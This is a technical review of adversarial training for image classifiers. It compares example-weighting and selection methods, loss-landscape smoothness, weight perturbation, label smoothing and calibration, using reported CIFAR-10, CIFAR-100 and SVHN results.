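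They compared it with GAIRAT and MAIL on CIFAR-10 using a WideResNet-34-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Weights | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 86.07% / 52.51% | 84.37% / 53.00% |
| GAIRAT | 86.20% / 41.39% | 85.01% / 48.71% |
| MAIL | 84.98% / 47.29% | 84.05% / 52.81% |
| MeoW | 87.03% / 53.92% | 85.07% / 55.60% |

MeoW is the only one of the three that beats equal weights under AutoAttack. The comparison is fairer for TRADES, because with standard training MeoW also adds a clean loss that the baseline lacks.

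The weights may not measure what Jianfu Zhang and colleagues intend. They describe the prototypes as typical samples, but in their implementation only images that the network misclassifies update the list. An image close to a prototype therefore resembles a common kind of mistake. The method may be separating common mistakes from rare ones, which is still sensible if the rare ones mostly involve odd images that the network could only memorise.

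### Are the harmful small-loss examples memorised hard ones?

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the papers classify images differently. Yu and colleagues use an image's loss at one moment, while Lee and colleagues use its record over many epochs. A hard image that the network has just memorised belongs in both categories, because it has a bad record and a small current loss.

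Most of the harmful copies in Yu and colleagues' experiment came from images whose losses were larger until the learning rate fell. The other studies found that harder images improve at this stage, while easy images have little left to gain. Yu and colleagues attribute the damage to weak attacks, but that explanation fits the results less well. If it were right, the most harmful copies should come from images the network had learned early, and those copies were mostly harmless.

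Dropping small-loss copies would then work by limiting memorisation. Once the loss on an image falls below the cut-off, the network stops training on it until the loss rises again. Skipping easy images does little harm, since the network classifies them correctly anyway, and the network never fits hard images beyond the cut-off.

This is an inference, and one result counts against it. The hardest images still have large losses at epoch 100, so if memorising them causes the overfitting, dropping large-loss copies at that point should have prevented it, but it didn't. Perhaps the cut removed too few images, since a network can memorise the next hardest images once the hardest are gone. Chengyu Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of CIFAR-10 before overfitting vanished, and Liu and colleagues saw the loss fall quickly late in training even in the fourth-hardest tenth. The outcomes also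 differ, since Yu and colleagues looked at whether robust accuracy declined late in training, while Lee and colleagues' main results concern how high it got.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply:

1. Rank all the training images by difficulty in one run.
2. Start a second run from a different random seed, and from the first learning-rate cut onwards note which images move into the small-loss range.
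3. In one copy of that run, permanently drop those of the newcomers that rank among the hardest. In another, drop the same number of newcomers from the easier part of the ranking. In a third, drop the same number at random.
4. Compare how far accuracy under AutoAttack falls between the best and last checkpoints.

If memorisation is the cause, only the first copy should stop overfitting, but if weak attacks are the cause, the second should do at least as well. Finding that few of the newcomers are hard would be enough to rule out the inference.

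Yu and colleagues report AutoAttack results for MLCAT but not for the runs in which they dropped copies. The missing results matter because leaving out small-loss copies stops the network from widening its margins on them, much as GAIRAT's tiny weights do, and GAIRAT looked robust only under PGD.

### What this means for weighting hard examples

Late in training, many of the images that GAIRAT and MAIL emphasise are ones the network can fit only by memorising them. The schedules make this worse because MAIL and VIR-AT switch on their weights at about epoch 75, after the network has learned most of what it can from easy images and around the time the learning rate falls.

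Chengyu Dong and colleagues go further and blame the inflated PGD scores of GAIRAT and MART on the emphasis on low-quality images. They show that removing such images from plain adversarial training narrows the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. But that can't be the whole explanation for GAIRAT, because SOVR improves robustness under AutoAttack, and MLCAT's loss scaling collapses even though it favours easy images.

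The effect of weighting probably also depends on which part of the loss is weighted. Extra weight on the ordinary adversarial loss pushes the network towards the label, even if the label is wrong. The TRADES penalty doesn't use the label, so it puts less pressure on the network to memorise a doubtful one. In the comparison with MeoW, MAIL reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.2 points when it weighted the adversarial loss and by 0.2 when it weighted the penalty, although its weights are also milder in the second case. ARoW, one of the more successful weighting methods, also weights the penalty.

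The greedy selection rule in Batch-in-Batch keeps extra copies of hard images, and it did poorly on CIFAR-100. Chengyu Dong and colleagues could discard 60% of that dataset with almost no loss of performance, so the extra copies may be mostly useless or even harmful.

Hard images can still be useful. Liu and colleagues trained on growing subsets, starting with the easiest images, and found that adding harder ones improved robustness if they stopped training early. A weighting rule would therefore need to distinguish images the network is still learning from those it can only memorise. A single probability, margin or step count can't do that, because both kinds of image look the same at the time of the update. Each image's losses from earlier epochs can help, and recording them takes almost no extra computation because the program already calculates them in every epoch.

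## Does selection make the loss smoother?

Leaving out examples could help by limiting memorisation. It could also help by making the model's loss smoother, so that the loss changes less, and more predictably, when an image changes slightly. Wu and colleagues think this happens when their Batch-in-Batch method drops every perturbed copy that the model already classifies correctly.

### The two loss landscapes

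A loss can be smooth in two senses. The *input loss landscape* is how the loss changes as the image changes and the network stays fixed, and the *weight loss landscape* is how it changes as the network's parameters change. Adversarial training flattens the input landscape by design, because it penalises any rise in loss within the perturbation limit, but it can make the weight landscape sharper.

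To plot the input landscape around an image, Wu and colleagues compute

$$L\big(f_\theta(x + t_1 r_1 + t_2 r_2),\, y\big)$$

on a grid of values for $t_1$ and $t_2$. The direction $r_1$ is the sign of the loss gradient, which is the direction FGSM takes, and $r_2$ is a random choice of +1 or −1 for each colour value. The plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space of 3,072 dimensions.

For the weight landscape, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) plots the adversarial loss along a random direction $d$ in parameter space:

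$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta + \alpha d}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The program scales each filter in $d$ to the length of the matching filter in the network. Without this scaling the plot could be misleading, because multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a typical network's output unchanged but changes how much a step of fixed size affects the network. The program also reruns PGD at every α. Earlier plots reused the perturbations from the original network, which badly understates the loss of the shifted network.

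A numerical alternative is to compute the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. These eigenvalues measure the curvature in the directions where the loss bends most.

### Why single-step training needs a nearly linear loss

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear within the limit. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ levels gives a loss of $0.5 + 0.1\delta - 0.02\delta^2$, with a limit of eight levels. The gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to 8, where the loss is 0.02, far below the 0.5 on the clean image. PGD with steps of two levels ends at 2 or 4, where the loss is 0.62 or 0.58. Training on the FGSM copy would teach the model nothing about the perturbations that raise its loss most.

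Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure how linear the loss is by *gradient alignment*, the average over images of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]^d .$$

It equals 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the box of permitted perturbations, and is close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points point in unrelated directions.

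In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In the same epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so one attack step had reached nearly as high a loss as many steps.

The same collapse happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find a filter with this effect in deep networks.

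Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds one minus the alignment to the training loss. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at any limit they tried, up to 32/255, whereas FGSM with a random start had 0% robust accuracy by 10/255. This is better evidence of cause than the timing of the collapse, because the experimenters changed the alignment themselves. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it differentiates through a gradient. It also doesn't prevent robust overfitting, as robust accuracy on test images still fell slightly in runs longer than 30 epochs.

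Choosing a milder copy is a cheaper way to stay where the loss is nearly linear. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, so a slightly shorter step is noticeably safer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps only because clipping makes the final perturbation shorter on average. When they shortened the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for a random start. (They stopped all three runs early.)

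*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the image also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity rather than to more varied data. N-FGSM, one of the two attacks in Batch-in-Batch, already adds such noise, so any smoothing from selection is in addition to the smoothing from noise.

### What Batch-in-Batch measured

Wu and colleagues looked at smoothness in three ways, all with respect to the input. They plotted loss surfaces around a CIFAR-10 frog image for six models, trained using N-FGSM or PGD-10 with no selection, greedy selection (GS, which keeps only the copies that fool the model) or balanced greedy selection (BG, which can also keep the clean image). With GS or BG, the surfaces looked smoother and closer to linear along the FGSM direction, and the plotted losses had a much smaller standard deviation. Their appendix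 has similar plots for ten images.

The grid runs from −0.1 to 0.1 in each direction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, only about 5% of the plotted area lies within a limit of 8/255, so the plots mostly show the loss on images that no permitted attack could produce. The standard deviation also doesn't measure linearity, because a steep, perfectly straight slope has a larger standard deviation than a gentle surface full of small bumps.

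They also tracked how often N-FGSM and PGD-10 fooled each model on the training images. If the loss is nearly linear, N-FGSM's single step should succeed about as often as PGD-10's ten. As training went on, PGD-10 became much more successful than N-FGSM against the models trained without selection, but not against the GS models.

This is the most useful of the three measurements, because it counts wrong predictions instead of comparing sizes of losses. But N-FGSM can move a pixel three times as far as PGD-10. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why N-FGSM did slightly better than PGD-10 against one GS model late in training, and the larger budget could also hide a real gap at other times. A single-step attack clipped to 8/255 would give a fairer comparison. Even then, equal success rates could mean that both attacks follow the same misleading gradient.

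For the remaining measurement, they attacked every training image from four starting points and took the standard deviation of the four losses. On average, it was much lower for the GS models, which suggests that an attack's result depends less on where it starts. But the attacks end at different perturbed versions of the image, so similar losses don't show that the loss is smooth between them.

### Low confidence also flattens the loss

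A model can have a flatter loss simply because it is less confident. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin. Suppose an attack moves the margin from 2 to −2. Now divide all the model's logits by ten, which changes none of its predictions:

| | Original logits | Logits divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after the attack | 2, −2 | 0.2, −0.2 |
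| Probability of the true class | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Loss | 0.13, 2.13 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Rise in loss | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Sag below a straight line, at the halfway point | 0.43 | 0.005 |

The same attack fools both models, but the rescaled model's loss surface is a tenth as steep and looks much straighter. The sag in the last row is 22% of the rise for the original model and 2.5% for the rescaled one, because the cross-entropy curve is close to linear over a short stretch. Low confidence alone would therefore produce a surface that is both flatter and more linear, which is how Wu and colleagues describe the surfaces of their GS and BG models.

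The spread of losses over starting points also shrinks with the logits, and the weight landscape has the same problem. If the last layer's parameters are divided by ten, the filter adjustment shrinks the random direction to match, so every point on the plot keeps the same predictions but has smaller logits.

There is good reason to suspect this in Batch-in-Batch, because Wu and colleagues find that their GS models are less confident. GS also stops training on a copy as soon as the model classifies it correctly, which probably keeps margins small, as GAIRAT's weights did.

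GS must do more than rescale the logits, because rescaling changes no predictions and GS changes robust accuracy under PGD-50. How much of the smoothness would remain without the rescaling is unknown. One could test this by multiplying each model's logits by a constant, chosen so that all the models have the same average confidence, and redrawing the plots. Gradient alignment would be another check, because it ignores the size of the gradient. With two classes, rescaling the logits doesn't change the alignment. With more classes it can change it somewhat, because the scale affects how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. Wu and colleagues cite GradAlign but don't report the alignment of their own models.

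### Flattening the weight landscape directly

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links the weight landscape to robust overfitting. In a run on CIFAR-10, test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The landscape was flat until then and sharpened afterwards as the gap between training and test robustness grew. By epoch 200, the network resisted PGD on 84% of training images and 43% of test images. TRADES, MART and early stopping produced flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than standard training.

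The method that the paper proposes is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which MLCAT adapts. It attacks the parameters as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $v_l$ is the change to layer $l$. With γ = 0.005, each layer moves by at most half a percent of its size. The program computes the update at the shifted parameters, returns to the original ones and applies the update there. All this adds about 8% to training time.

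These are the results on CIFAR-10, as clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks are WideResNet-34-10, or WideResNet-28-10 in the last row.

| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.07 / 52.60 | 85.57 / 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 / 53.08 | 85.36 / 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 / 51.10 | 84.43 / 54.23 |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 / 59.53 | 88.25 / 60.05 |

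AutoAttack includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so lower confidence can't explain these gains. But a flatter landscape doesn't always mean higher robustness. Early stopping had the flattest landscape of the methods compared but not the highest robustness, because it ends training when the network resists only about 60% of attacks on its own training images. Large enough random changes to the parameters flattened the landscape about as much as AWP did but made the network less robust. A large γ also gave a very flat landscape and lower robustness.

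*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. The results partly support this. With a PreActResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint and by 2.6 at the best one. The 2.6-point gain is what AWP adds beyond stopping training at the right time, and it is still larger than most gains from weighting examples.

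### Why attacks sharpen the weight landscape

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, prove that stronger attacks in training give a sharper landscape, for a linear model with two classes and a limit on the straight-line length of the perturbation. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|$, so the loss on one image is

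$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(y\,\theta \cdot x \, - \, \epsilon \|\theta\|)}\big).$$

Its second derivatives with respect to θ contain the term

$$s \, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\theta\|} \left( I - \frac{\theta \theta^{\top}}{\|\theta\|^2} \right),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model gives the wrong class under attack. This adds a curvature of $s\epsilon/\|\theta\|$ in every direction except along θ itself. The reason is that the worst perturbation depends on θ. If the parameters turn, the attack turns with them, and the loss bends upwards on both sides.

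Yamada and colleagues assume that every image's loss is at its own minimum, which makes $s$ equal to one half and removes all the other terms. Real data can't satisfy this assumption, because it requires $yx = \epsilon\theta/\|\theta\|$ for every image, which would make all the images the same point up to sign. However, the term above remains without the assumption, so the mechanism applies more generally than the proof does.

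Their experiments support this. For a linear model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian grew almost in proportion to the perturbation limit. Training the same model on random noise barely sharpened its loss landscape. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the landscape sharpened as the limit rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack widened from 5.1 points with no perturbation to 12.8 at 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255.

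A method can therefore improve one landscape and worsen the other. Wu and colleagues' three measurements all concern the input landscape, so we can't use them to judge whether selection offsets the sharpening of the weight landscape.

### Smoothing vulnerable images more

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, smooth both landscapes and set the strength of the smoothing for each image. They define an image's vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack, and find that vulnerability becomes more uneven across images as training goes on. They argue that this happens because training lowers the average loss by sacrificing some images to protect others.

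Their method, ISEAT, adds a penalty to the loss of AWP:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \, w_i \, \big\| f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i) - f_\theta(x_i) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $f$ denotes the logits. The penalty compares the perturbed image on the perturbed network with the clean image on the original network, so it discourages changes in the logits from either perturbation. The weight $w_i$ depends on the image's rank within the batch, falling in equal steps from 1 for the most vulnerable image to nearly 0 for the least. Unlike in GAIRAT, every image keeps its full adversarial loss.

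On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, ISEAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.42% to 56.54% at about the same clean accuracy. With a PreActResNet-18 it gained 6.6 points on SVHN and 3.1 on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell by three points. To separate the ingredients, Li and Spratling fine-tuned one adversarially trained network in several ways:

| Added to standard training | Clean | AutoAttack |
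|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| Input smoothing, weighted by rank | 84.10% | 54.50% |
| Weight smoothing (AWP) | 86.04% | 55.26% |
| Both, equal weights | 85.15% | 56.20% |
| Both, penalty on the most vulnerable 10% only | 85.53% | 56.36% |
| Both, weighted by rank | 85.63% | 56.46% |

Smoothing with equal weights accounts for 2.8 of the 3.0 points. Ranking the images adds about a quarter of a point, not much more than the spread between runs. MLCAT makes nearly the opposite choice of images, applying weight perturbation to small-loss copies, and it also gained less than a point over plain AWP. Using smoothing at all seems to matter far more than choosing which images get it.

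How evenly vulnerability is spread across images isn't a very good guide to robustness. In an earlier comparison using a PreActResNet-18, penalising only the most vulnerable 10% of images cut the standard deviation of vulnerability from 0.467 to 0.196 and raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 51.78% to 55.95%. Training with extra unlabelled images barely reduced the standard deviation, to 0.443, but raised accuracy to 57.68%. The standard deviation also depends on the scale of the logits, because vulnerability is a difference between losses.

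The loss can also be too flat. For about 14% of the training images, no perturbation along the attack's direction, however large, changed the model's prediction. Some of these images became unrecognisable to a person, but the model still gave the original label with high confidence. Li and Spratling call this "disordered robustness" and acknowledge that ISEAT doesn't fix it.

### Sparse attacks

A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that single-step training against such attacks collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had 0.0% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of strong sparse attacks, when allowed to change 20 pixels.

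Shortening the perturbation doesn't help here. The single-step attack changed the wrong pixels, so the model resisted most copies along the line from the clean image to the single-step copy. GradAlign and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient for the same reason.

Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how the loss changes with the model's weights. A small weight update can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which abruptly changes the gradient for the next update. Their bound on this change grows with the distance between the two perturbations, which is much larger for sparse attacks than for the usual attacks. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were also higher for sparse attacks, even when the attack could change only one pixel.

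The proposed remedy is to smooth the training loss by using targets that spread some probability over other classes and a loss that includes the clean image. Combined with the noise from N-FGSM, these changes raised the single-step model's accuracy from 0.0% to 63.0%. The best 20-step training reached 65.5% but took six times as long.

In one of their experiments, twenty-step training collapsed when every attack ran all twenty steps, but not when each attack stopped as soon as the model misclassified the example, as in friendly adversarial training. Stopping early also kept the gradients with respect to the parameters much smaller, and the trained model withstood strong attacks. So choosing a milder copy can make the loss smoother with respect to the weights, at least for sparse attacks.

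### Smooth or merely hard to attack?

A model can seem robust because an attacker can't use the gradient of its loss to find inputs that increase the loss. Researchers call this *gradient masking* or gradient obfuscation. It can happen because the network contains a discontinuous function, its output is random, or the gradient is close to zero.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, studied six defences with rough loss surfaces. Their attack is PGD, except that each step follows the average gradient of several points sampled around the current copy with Gaussian noise. This amounts to climbing a smoothed version of the loss, in which the small bumps average out.

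For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging several gradients at each step of a 100-step PGD attack cut one defence's accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% and another's from 48.2% to 30.7%. The extra gradient computations don't fully explain these drops, because ten averaged steps left the second defence with 33.1% accuracy, far below the 48.2% left by a hundred ordinary steps.

A smooth input landscape therefore helps anyone testing a model, because it makes PGD more trustworthy. Judging by its plots, Batch-in-Batch's main problem is probably not a rough surface but the one GAIRAT had, where small margins sent the cross-entropy gradient in the wrong direction. An attack on the difference between logits would reveal this, but averaging over nearby points wouldn't, because the average would be wrong too.

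## Does selection make the model less confident, and does that help?

Wu and colleagues found that selection made their models less confident, and this lower confidence could explain much of the smoothness in Batch-in-Batch's loss plots. They count it as a benefit because overconfident models tend to generalise poorly.

### How Batch-in-Batch measures confidence

For a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes, they compute the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

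$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k .$$

With ten classes, this is at its minimum of 2.30 when every class has a probability of 0.1. It is 4.15 when one class has 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The formula doesn't use the label, so a confident mistake scores the same as a confident correct answer.

Wu and colleagues tracked the networks' average confidence on the CIFAR-10 training and test sets during training with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With both N-FGSM and PGD-10, the models trained with selection were less confident on both sets than those trained without it. They show this only as curves, and it isn't clear whether the images were clean or perturbed.

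The idea comes from label smoothing. If smoothing spreads a share $s$ of the target probability evenly over all classes, the loss becomes $1-s$ times the ordinary cross-entropy plus $s$ times the quantity above. Label smoothing therefore lowers this quantity directly, whereas selection lowers it as a side effect.

The measure only roughly tracks the probability of the predicted class, which is the usual meaning of confidence, because the smallest probabilities dominate it. Suppose a model gives two classes 0.5 and 0.492 and the other eight 0.001 each. The top two classes are almost tied, yet the model scores 5.67, well above the 4.15 of the model that gives its predicted class 91%. The measure is roughly the highest logit minus the average logit, so it falls whenever all the logits shrink, even if no prediction changes.

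### Why lower confidence is not better calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big| ,$$

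where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Take three invented models that make the same predictions on 100 images and differ only in confidence:

| | Confidence on 60 images, 80% right | Confidence on 40 images, 50% right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Underconfident | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Calibration improves from the first row to the second, but in the third it is worse than in the first. A low ECE isn't enough by itself either. A model with a confidence of 0.68 on every image would also have an ECE of zero here, since 68 of the 100 predictions are right, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which ones.

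Whether lower confidence helps therefore depends on whether the model starts out overconfident or underconfident. Ordinary networks are usually overconfident, but adversarially trained ones are mostly underconfident on clean images. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) found this for 21 of 23 models from RobustBench, using a signed version of ECE that is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.39 for 14 of the 15 models and was −0.01 for the other. The model at 0.39 classified 86% of clean images correctly, so its average confidence must have been about 47%.

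Underconfidence was a poor guide to robustness. Four of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 49% and 56%, and their signed errors were 0.09, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.39. A much more robust model, at 66%, also had 0.09. (In the signed version, overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out, so a value near zero doesn't prove good calibration.)

Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a two-class model. Suppose that among images that look identical, a share $z$ belongs to class A and the rest to class B. Ordinary training does best by giving A a probability of $z$, which is perfect calibration. Now let an attacker lower the probability of whichever class is correct by β. If the model gives A a probability of α on the clean image, the average loss under attack is

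$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and it is lowest at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. With $z = 0.9$ and β = 0.2, the best clean prediction is 0.74. A prediction of 0.9 would leave B only 0.1, and the attacker could remove all of that on the images that really are B, where the loss would become infinite. The proof treats β as fixed, although adversarial training is meant to reduce it.

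*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, but not always better calibrated on clean images. The paper defines overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, which falls whenever a model becomes less confident about everything. On clean images, confidence distinguished right from wrong predictions about equally well in both groups. Under PGD attack, it still distinguished them for the robust models but not for the ordinary ones.

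The reported average expected calibration error (ECE) on clean CIFAR-10 images is 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure looks wrong, because a network that is right 95% of the time with confidence close to 1 has an ECE of about 0.05.

So selection could improve calibration under attack while making it worse on clean images. Suppose a model has 78% clean accuracy, 45% robust accuracy and an average confidence of 60% on both kinds of image. It is underconfident by 18 points on the clean images and overconfident by 15 on the perturbed ones, so lowering its confidence on both would widen the first gap and shrink the second. Wu and colleagues didn't measure calibration on either kind of image.

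An attacker can also target a model's confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that such attacks can ruin confidence scores without changing accuracy, even for robustly trained classifiers. In Ledda and colleagues' tests, attacks moved the signed error of one adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.09 down to −0.06 or up to 0.22.

### How confidence grows during robust overfitting

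The better argument for lower confidence concerns the training data. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, tracked the probability a ResNet-18 assigned to the true class on the CIFAR-10 training data. With standard adversarial training, the average rose to at least 0.5 after the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 100. The share of examples with a loss below 0.5, which means a true-class probability above 0.61, grew to more than 40%. Robust accuracy on test images declines during the same period.

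They compared this with two methods that reduce robust overfitting. The weight-perturbation version of MLCAT raises the loss on small-loss copies. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues proposed the other method, *temporal ensembling*, to limit memorisation. It keeps a running average of each image's past predictions and penalises the squared distance between that average and the current prediction, so the network can't quickly become certain about an image it was unsure of for many epochs.

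| Method | Training data with a loss below 0.5 | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Over 40% | 48.04% | 42.64% |
| Temporal ensembling | Between the other two | 49.99% | 48.95% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | About 20% | 50.43% | 49.96% |

With MLCAT, the average true-class probability rose slowly, to only about 0.4 by epoch 200. When Hameed and Buesser added a loss on clean images to either method, true-class probabilities rose and robust accuracy fell.

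Temporal ensembling failed on SVHN, where accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.81% to 39.65% between the two checkpoints, much as in standard training. Hameed and Buesser attribute this to the network fitting SVHN with high confidence very early, so that the running average of its predictions is already confident when the penalty switches on and the penalty has little effect. MLCAT, which doesn't rely on past predictions, ended at 49.20%.

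### Softening the labels of hard images

Lee and colleagues limit confidence directly, mostly on images the model is likely to memorise. Dropping the hardest images had reduced clean accuracy, so their method, *difficulty-proportional label smoothing* (DPLS), keeps every image and softens its label according to the image's difficulty.

For the first 90 epochs, the program trains as usual and counts how often the model misclassifies each clean training image. It then rescales the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $s_i$ of 0 and the hardest has 1. From then on, the label of image $i$ gives the true class

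$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and splits the remaining $1-\lambda_i$ equally among the other classes. The constant λ is the value for the hardest image, and Lee and colleagues choose it for each dataset and training method. With ten classes and an invented λ of 0.5, the labels look like this:

| Difficulty | True class | Each other class | Logit margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
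| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | No limit |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.022 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 2.2 |

The last column shows how this limits memorisation. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the network can keep becoming more confident. With a softened label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label, and increasing the margin beyond that point raises the loss. Greedy selection instead stops raising any copy's margin as soon as it passes zero, whether the image is easy or hard.

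Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with uniform label smoothing of the same average strength. Each cell gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, first under PGD and then under adaptive auto attack, the stronger test.

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.44 / 51.80 | 57.20 / 51.99 | 58.43 / 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.82 / 27.36 | 32.26 / 27.67 | 35.10 / 29.33 |
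| SVHN | 52.88 / 35.20 | 66.20 / 38.44 | 76.53 / 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 36.49 / 33.12 | 35.66 / 32.05 | 38.27 / 34.75 |

Comparing uniform smoothing with DPLS is the most useful way to judge the effect of low confidence, because both soften the labels by the same amount on average. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing gained 0.2 points under the stronger attack and DPLS gained 2.2. In a separate test, smoothing only the hardest images raised robust accuracy, while smoothing only easier ones lowered it. So it matters very much which images the model is less confident about. *FedLAS* (2026), which is not about adversarial training, similarly argues that the degree of smoothing should vary by example because the model is already underconfident on some.

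Under the stronger attack, DPLS also did better than dropping the hardest 10% of images, on all four datasets and with both PGD training and TRADES. With PGD training, its clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the baseline's except on STL-10, where it fell by 0.8 points. Adding DPLS to TRADES with AWP raised robust accuracy only from 55.54% to 56.09%, perhaps because AWP already prevents much of the same overfitting.

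### Less memorisation or thinner margins?

Low confidence may mean that the model hasn't memorised its labels, or that its margins are thin enough for a slightly better attack to cross. There are clear examples of both. MLCAT's weight perturbation kept confidence on the training data low and gained about two points under AutoAttack. GAIRAT shrank the logit margins of nearly all its training images and lost about ten points.

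Low confidence alone can't settle the matter, because it may reflect only the scale of the logits. These measurements would be more informative:

| Measurement | If the model memorises less | If its margins are thin |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability on training images, by difficulty | Falls mainly on hard images | Falls on easy images too |
| Gap between PGD and AutoAttack | Stays about the same | Grows |
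| Smallest perturbation that changes a correct test prediction | Same size or larger | Smaller |
| Fall in AutoAttack accuracy from best to last checkpoint | Shrinks | May not change |

For the third row, *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a version of the C&W attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation. The perturbation's length is a distance between images, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but a weak attack can still overestimate the minimum length.

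Another option is to replace the model's stated confidence with a vote. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. Here confidence is the share $p$ of copies that vote for the winner, and Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, use the known guarantee that no perturbation shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

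can overturn a correct vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a 90% majority guarantees a distance of 0.64 and a 60% majority only 0.13. In this setting, lower confidence does mean a smaller guaranteed margin. Rescaling the logits changes no votes, so comparing votes for models trained with and without selection would avoid the scaling problem. (The guarantee covers the vote, not the network's prediction on a single image.)

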